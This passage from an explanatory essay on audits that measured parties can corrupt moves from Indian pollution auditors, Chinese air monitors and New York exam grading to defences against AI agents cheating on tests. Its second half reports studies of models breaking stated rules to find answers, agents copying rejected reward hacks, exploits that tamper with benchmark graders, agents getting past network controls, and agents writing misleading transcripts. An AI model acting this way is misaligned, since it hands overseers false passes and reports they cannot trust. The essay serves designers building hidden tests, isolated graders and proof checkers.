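The experiment can't directly show how much each part of the new rules contributed, because every plant under those rules got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately.

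They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors are assigned at random but nobody checks their work, a plant can still bribe them. Back-checks help less if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, even an independent auditor is tempted to skip them. A higher fee alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

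The best evidence about any single part of the new rules concerns the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but didn't jump at the other plants. However, the researchers also showed auditors their first-year scores to explain the bonus. Some auditors may have become more careful because they learned that someone was comparing their readings with the back-checks.

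The evidence for the back-checks themselves is weaker. Late in the second year, the engineers also began checking plants under the old rules, without telling auditors beforehand. Auditors who had recently had one of these plants checked then reported more accurately at other plants under the old rules, presumably because they realized those plants could be checked too.

More frequent inspections alone seem to have achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues to the study's funder, describes a parallel experiment that doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The result was preliminary, and the estimated reduction of about 0.1 standard deviations is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. The researchers attribute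 the lack of a significant reduction to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

The audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the extra monitoring and the equipment plants bought to reduce pollution. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300 per plant but call these figures far from definitive. They had to borrow estimates of the harm pollution does and left out the running costs of pollution controls.

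### The version Gujarat adopted

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and didn't take effect until 2015. Software then assigned auditors at random, and plants paid a fixed fee. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. One former official said the regulator had adopted only the feasible suggestions. Gujarat was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020).

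Nobody has repeated the original comparison to see whether the partial reform works, but CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, suggests that it may not. The chapter examined 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019 and found that their air pollution figures didn't match those from the regulator's inspections or, where plants had them, continuous monitors. It doesn't give the size or direction of the differences, and readings taken on different days would differ somewhat anyway. The regulator was also poorly placed to add back-checks, because the number of permits it had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020, while the state government abolished 223 of the regulator's posts.

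Other states were slower. OSPCB (2017), an order from Odisha's pollution board, called for the board to choose auditors at random and pay them itself, but 3ie reports that the board had not changed its system by 2019. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment and allow the government to bar auditors who falsify data, but the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

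Random assignment of auditors has spread more easily than back-checks because software can do it at almost no cost, while back-checks need skilled people in the field every year. Without back-checks, though, a plant can still bribe its auditor.

### Replacing the auditor with a machine

An automatic monitor avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to write down the reading. In 2012, China began switching its cities to automatic air monitors that sent their readings directly to the national government. Local officials had previously supplied the data, even though their superiors judged them partly on air quality.

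*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compares readings just before and after each city's monitoring became automatic. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Real pollution is unlikely to have jumped in so many cities on the days they switched, so if the new readings were accurate, the old ones were too low. Some of that error may have come from poor equipment or careless sampling rather than cheating. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that people had been taking too few precautions because they believed the old figures.

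Automation protects a reading after the monitor takes it, but people can still tamper with the air entering the monitor. In 2016, officials in Xi'an were caught blocking monitors' inlets with cotton to lower the readings, and a court later jailed several people. This tampering is harder to hide than a false number in a report, because someone has to visit the equipment and the readings may differ oddly from those of nearby monitors. Designers still have to guard the sensor, and the same is true of the on-board fuel meters in European cars.

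Accurate readings also need to have consequences for the plant. J-PAL describes an experiment in Surat with 344 factories whose monitors sent live particulate readings to the regulator. Half of them joined an emissions market, in which a plant needs permits for what it emits. These plants cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the others. All the factories had monitors, so the difference came from the market. A market also gives a plant a reason to reduce every unit of pollution, while a pass mark matters only to a plant that might cross it. But a plant needs fewer permits if it under-reports its emissions, so it still has a reason to tamper with its monitor.

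### Teachers who marked their own students

New York's Regents exams show the same problem, even though candidates don't pay the examiners. Students need to pass several of these exams to graduate from high school, usually with a score of at least 65 out of 100. Teachers used to grade papers from their own schools, and the state required them to regrade math and science papers that scored just below passing.

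*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie, Jacob and Rockoff, 2019) found far too few scores just below the pass marks and far too many at or just above them, and estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass marks. Bunching is stronger evidence of manipulation here than in a factory, because a factory can adjust its equipment to run just under a limit, but a student can't aim for exactly 65 and reliably avoid 64.

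In 2011, the state stopped the second marking of papers that had narrowly failed. New York City then began having teachers from other schools mark the exams, and the bunching disappeared without larger penalties or a new exam. Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers had been responding to bonuses or school ratings. Many probably wanted to help students who had narrowly failed, so a penalty aimed at teachers who cheat for personal gain might have missed the main cause.

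An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. More accurate marking was therefore worse for some students near the pass mark, even though it made the score a better guide to what they knew.

### Would this work at a demanding bar?

Gujarat, China and New York all removed or reduced the control that people with a stake in the result had over the measurement. This was possible because someone else could measure the same thing. An engineer can take another water sample, and a teacher from a different school can read the same exam paper. The reforms differed in expense, since New York mainly had to reorganize its exam marking, while Gujarat needed repeated fieldwork and China had to install and protect equipment across the country.

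None of these reforms involved a threshold that few candidates could meet honestly. More than half of the back-checked readings in Gujarat were within the limit, even under the old rules. The Regents pass mark is a graduation requirement that the state expects ordinary students to meet, and China's monitors measure pollution without applying a pass-fail threshold.

Gujarat's figures give a rough idea of what might happen under a stricter limit. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, they passed about 65% of the readings that should have failed under the old rules and 14% under the new ones. Suppose only one reading in 100 truly met the limit. At the 14% rate, auditors would pass about 14 bad readings for each good one, so 93% of passes would be false. For half of the passes to be genuine, auditors could pass no more than about 1% of the bad readings.

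The real rate might be worse, because more plants would need a false report and each would have more to gain from one. But only about 15 readings in 100 would pass, so the engineers could back-check every pass with fewer visits than the 20 per 100 that Duflo and colleagues paid for.

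## Do hidden tests, isolated graders and proof checkers close the gap for AI work?

A designer can rerun a test on an AI agent's program at almost no cost, whereas an engineer has to travel to a factory to repeat a pollution reading. But the test has to run the agent's code, and code written to cheat can interfere with a rerun as easily as with the first run. Designers have tried defenses that range from asking agents not to cheat to accepting only work that a machine can prove correct.

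### Telling models not to cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well instructions prevent cheating. The researchers gave 22 models from seven companies 23 security puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a program or cipher to find a hidden string called a flag. Each model attempted every puzzle once with no instruction about cheating, once with a request to solve it legitimately, and once with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. The models could search the internet for published solutions. An AI judge, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers then checked the transcripts for cheating.

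| Measure | No instruction | Request | List and threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that involved cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Puzzles passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Puzzles passed honestly | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

Without an instruction not to cheat, 21 of the 22 models cheated. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, but only two honestly. Honest passes became more common when the instructions forbade cheating, perhaps because some models that would have looked up the answer worked it out instead.

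Part of the improvement probably came from telling models what the rules were. Nobody had forbidden web searches in the first condition, and 161 of the 167 attempts counted as cheating involved searching for solutions. The strictest condition gives clearer evidence of rule-breaking, because in seven attempts the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

The strictest instruction cut cheating by web search from 161 attempts to 25, but cheating by searching the test machine rose from 15 to 20, and seven models that hadn't searched the machine before began to do so. Total cheating also seemed to rise in a few models, though Kouremetis and colleagues couldn't distinguish these increases from chance. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, tried to cheat on 7 puzzles with no instruction and on 16 with the milder instruction.

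The remaining cheats made up a larger share of passes where honest passes were rare. Under the strictest instruction, eight models each passed five puzzles or fewer, and 6 of their 24 passes involved cheating, compared with 5 of 161 for the other 14 models. This is weak evidence because two models account for five of the six cheats in the first group, but the base-rate calculation predicts the same pattern.

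Other tests also found that rules reduce cheating without ending it. Roth and colleagues saw less hacking in their games when they forbade it, but no model stopped completely. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets rules for each of its security tasks, yet five leading models each cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of their 475 runs, according to The Decoder. Instructions make a model less likely to cheat, but they leave every route to a false pass open.

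### Rejecting a cheat that other agents have seen

A designer can also let agents try to cheat, then reject the results. This becomes harder when agents work in teams, according to experiments with about 20,000 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Each programming problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent could only fail the test or report it. Agents could see a record of their teammates' code, labeled as accepted or rejected.

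Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated, although that cheat was nearly always labeled "rejected." In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the copying rate only from 96% to 68%.

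Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents permission to cheat and a method for doing it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves working code in the record, so any later agent can copy it instead of having to find an exploit. Deleting rejected code from the record is therefore an obvious precaution.

Warnings helped more than labels did. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest teammate sent a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after a second warning, only 2 did. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

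The reviewer kept out nearly all the false passes. But a reviewer that misses a fixed share of cheats will let more through as cheating spreads. These problems also had no honest way to pass, which may have made the agents more likely to copy than they would be on ordinary work.

### Keeping some of the tests hidden

Hidden tests are the part of a test suite that the designer withholds until the agent has finished. They keep an agent from passing by tuning its work to the visible tests, because memorized answers to those tests don't cover the hidden ones.

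*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between visible and hidden test results on 30 large programming tasks, up to an entire operating system. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features in ways the written specification already required. For example, the visible tests for a database covered joining tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

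Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, regardless of how many hidden ones they passed. For tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, the visible pass rate exceeded the hidden one by at most 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The cutoff for the worst tenth of gaps rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the reference solution's length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap.

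These results fit the claim that false passes increase as tasks get more demanding, but they don't show how many of those passes came from gaming. One agent was plainly gaming when it wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers. Other programs had features that worked alone but not together, which may only reflect poor engineering. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, whereas Khalifa and colleagues caution that failing hidden tests isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if many failures were honest mistakes. Hidden tests help the designer in either case because they catch both kinds of false pass.

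Hidden tests fail when they miss the same cases as the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) documents three cases in which an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 used a shortcut that passed both sets, because the tests covered too narrow a range. It reports no other hack that passed every hidden test of a clearly stated problem, so such hacks were rare among models that nobody had told to look for shortcuts. Hidden tests also have to stay hidden, and an agent that can submit repeatedly and see its score each time can gradually work out what they contain.

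### Benchmarks that agents can pass by hacking alone

An agent can tamper with the program that runs the tests even when the tests are hidden. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor called BenchJack and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks, and identified 219 flaws. In some benchmarks the agent could reach the answers, and in others the grader relied on reports from an environment that the agent's own code controlled.

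Another audit, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), found a lower rate. Three models attacked 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the graders' code, and at least one model succeeded on 409 of them, or 22%. The rates probably differ partly because BenchJack studied each benchmark's code before attacking it.

Both audits measured what a deliberate attacker can do. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, instead examined 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. They found reward hacking in 67.0% of the transcripts from one science benchmark and on 66.7% of the tasks in another benchmark, AutoLab. Their definition of reward hacking is broad, and one example is an agent that earned full marks by reproducing a published solution. This broke no rule, but it didn't show that the agent could find a solution itself.

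Repairs worked only on some benchmarks. After one round of patches, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits failed, but when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again, it found new ones. The patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. The others had design flaws that no patch to the code could fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place.

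*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a similar process in which a third agent checks that a legitimate solution still passes after each repair. Without that check, a repair could block every cheat by rejecting all solutions. An attack success rate of zero means only that this attacker found no more exploits.

### Moving the verdict out of the agent's reach

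An isolated grader doesn't share an environment with the agent. The most thorough version so far is SplitBench, which Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues built to convert existing benchmarks to isolated grading (*Who Grades the Agent?*, 2026). The agent works in one environment, and when it finishes, SplitBench copies the agent's files into a fresh one. A program outside both environments stores the expected answers, sends inputs to the agent's code and checks the outputs against those answers.

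Suppose the task is to add a feature that returns every second letter of a word. The outside program sends "abcdef" and checks that the reply is "ace." The agent's code can take over the entire environment where it runs, but it can't find "ace" there or mark its own answer correct, so it can pass only by sending back the right letters.

AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. When SplitBench and the original graders graded the same work, they agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks. SplitBench accepted none, but the researchers used only conversions that had already rejected the attacks prepared for them.

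In a later, fairer test, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to obtain passes without solving the tasks, and let it read all the grading code in half the attempts. Of the 307 attempts it completed, 64 succeeded. None exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, but 47 exploited weak tests already in the original benchmarks. One task was to count the tokens (fragments of text) in a dataset and write the count to a file. The test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so in one attempt Claude wrote down every number below ten million.

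Isolation therefore blocks tampering but doesn't fix tests that require too little. *BenchShield* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. Running the grader in a separate environment removed 82% to 95% of the exposures in four of the seven categories the paper examined. Two categories persisted under every form of isolation. In one, the grader awards a pass when something crashes, and in the other, the test doesn't measure what the task was meant to achieve.

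Good isolation doesn't have to make honest work harder. When Thaman hardened the environment in his benchmark, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and task success stayed at about 83%. But models may keep trying to cheat, as they did in the sealed environment Gui built, so the designer depends on the seal, which can break. In July 2026, according to Houlamy and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's internal security evaluations got past network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for material related to their tasks.

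SplitBench also can't grade speed targets like the one in the timer example, because the agent's code controls its whole environment, possibly including the clock. A designer who wants a tenfold speedup still needs a clock the agent can't alter and a limit, like the minimum running times in *SOL-ExecBench*, to expose impossible readings.

### Why a proof checker leaves only one way to pass

For some work, the designer can replace the sample of test cases with a proof that covers every case. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A checker is *sound* if it accepts only files that prove their statements.

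In the earlier notation, let G(s) be 1 if file s contains a valid proof of the formal statement and 0 otherwise, and let M(s) be 1 if the checker accepts the file. Soundness means that G(s) = 1 whenever M(s) = 1, so no file can be a false pass. Passes are rarer for a harder theorem, but they are just as trustworthy. With a sound checker, every row of the earlier base-rate table would have zero gamed passes, and searching through more candidates would not add any.

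The designer still has to maintain the conditions that make the checker sound. The checker must run where the candidate can't alter it, and it must reject files that add convenient axioms or use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The same precautions apply whether the theorem is easy or famous.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was a very demanding bar. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. An input's influence measures how much changing it alters the polynomial's value on average. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial has degree d and its variance doesn't shrink toward zero, at least one input has an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed polynomial in d. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer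 needs.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had been open since 2008. Aaronson, who co-proposed it, recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) an attempted solution from 2019 that turned out to be wrong. In November 2026, an AI system at the company Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture, and the company's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) includes a complete version of the proof in Lean. Lean's checker would have rejected a file with a gap, so nobody had to judge whether the system was honest or whether its argument merely looked convincing.

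Experts have also read and understood that proof, but this won't always be possible. The Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Anthropic models produced later the same month has 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). At one line a second, reading it would take about 200 days without a break.

Ordinary written proofs are much easier to get wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind review of 200 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct." In another case, ChatGPT drafted a proof that needed a function to give different outputs for different inputs, but the function it chose didn't. Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, replaced the function with one that worked while writing the Lean version. The mathematicians noticed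 only after the formal proof was finished, according to *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026).

### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes the statement in the file, which may differ from the intended statement. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The statement "There are two different numbers a and b for which a − b = 0" is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean accepts a proof of it if the file declares a and b as natural numbers, because 2 − 5 is then 0.

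*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors of this kind in a widely used set of problems for testing AI provers. Some formal statements left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or covered only nonnegative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. A model that proved the easier statement got full credit.

Sometimes the original problem is unclear too. In January 2026, Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem 728, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the problem was vaguely worded on its website and Erdős's intention was uncertain. The checker could confirm the proof, but people had to decide whether it answered his question. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that several attempts to formalize Problem 978 led to a refinement of the original problem.

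Faulty statements bring back the base-rate problem. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 formal versions of open problems, and 20 are accidentally easy because they misstate the problem. If a prover solves all 20 and 2 of the 980 faithful ones, it produces 22 valid proofs, but 20 of them don't solve the intended problems. Those 20 are artifacts, but they could become gaming if the prover also wrote the statements, so the designer should finalize each statement before the search begins.

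This weakness is easier to manage than the others, because people only need to check the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is. In the example, that means checking 22 statements. *Formal Conjectures* also runs AI provers on its collection from time to time, so that surprisingly easy proofs expose faulty statements.

### Work that no proof can certify

A proof checker works only where someone can state the true outcome precisely, which is possible in mathematics and for some properties of software. For example, a designer could require a proof that a fast program gives the same output as a slow one for every possible input. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged could not have met that requirement. But a program's speed on its users' machines, the cleanliness of exhaust and a drug's effect are physical facts that someone has to measure. For a large program, a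 full specification may also be so long that errors in it are hard to spot.

Much valuable work, including software design and most research, has no such specification. For this work, designers rely on judgment, with tests as part of the evidence. *sudo L7* (2026) grades AI engineering work against a rubric that enters the environment only after the agent has finished. The grader receives both the test results and the agent's code changes, so it can detect whether the agent rewrote the tests.

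Reviewers can also read the transcript of an agent's work. AISI does this by hand for all its published capability evaluations and knows of no successful cheat in the results it reports, though it can't know how many it missed. Automated review is less dependable on long transcripts. The AI judge that Kouremetis and colleagues used overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a pattern search and human reviewers. An agent also writes much of its own transcript and may mislead whoever reads it.

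When a threshold is so demanding that few passes are genuine, even a good reviewer can approve mostly bad work. Suppose 1,000 candidates pass a test and only 10 deserve to. A reviewer who catches 95% of false passes and approves every real one still lets about 50 false ones through, so 83% of the approved work is bad. If grader isolation and better tests first stop nine-tenths of the false passes, the same reviewer lets through about 5, and two-thirds of the approved work is good. This assumes the remaining false passes are no harder to spot than the ones already stopped. As with rescoring in drug discovery, the reviewer helps most by looking for errors that the tests are likely to miss.
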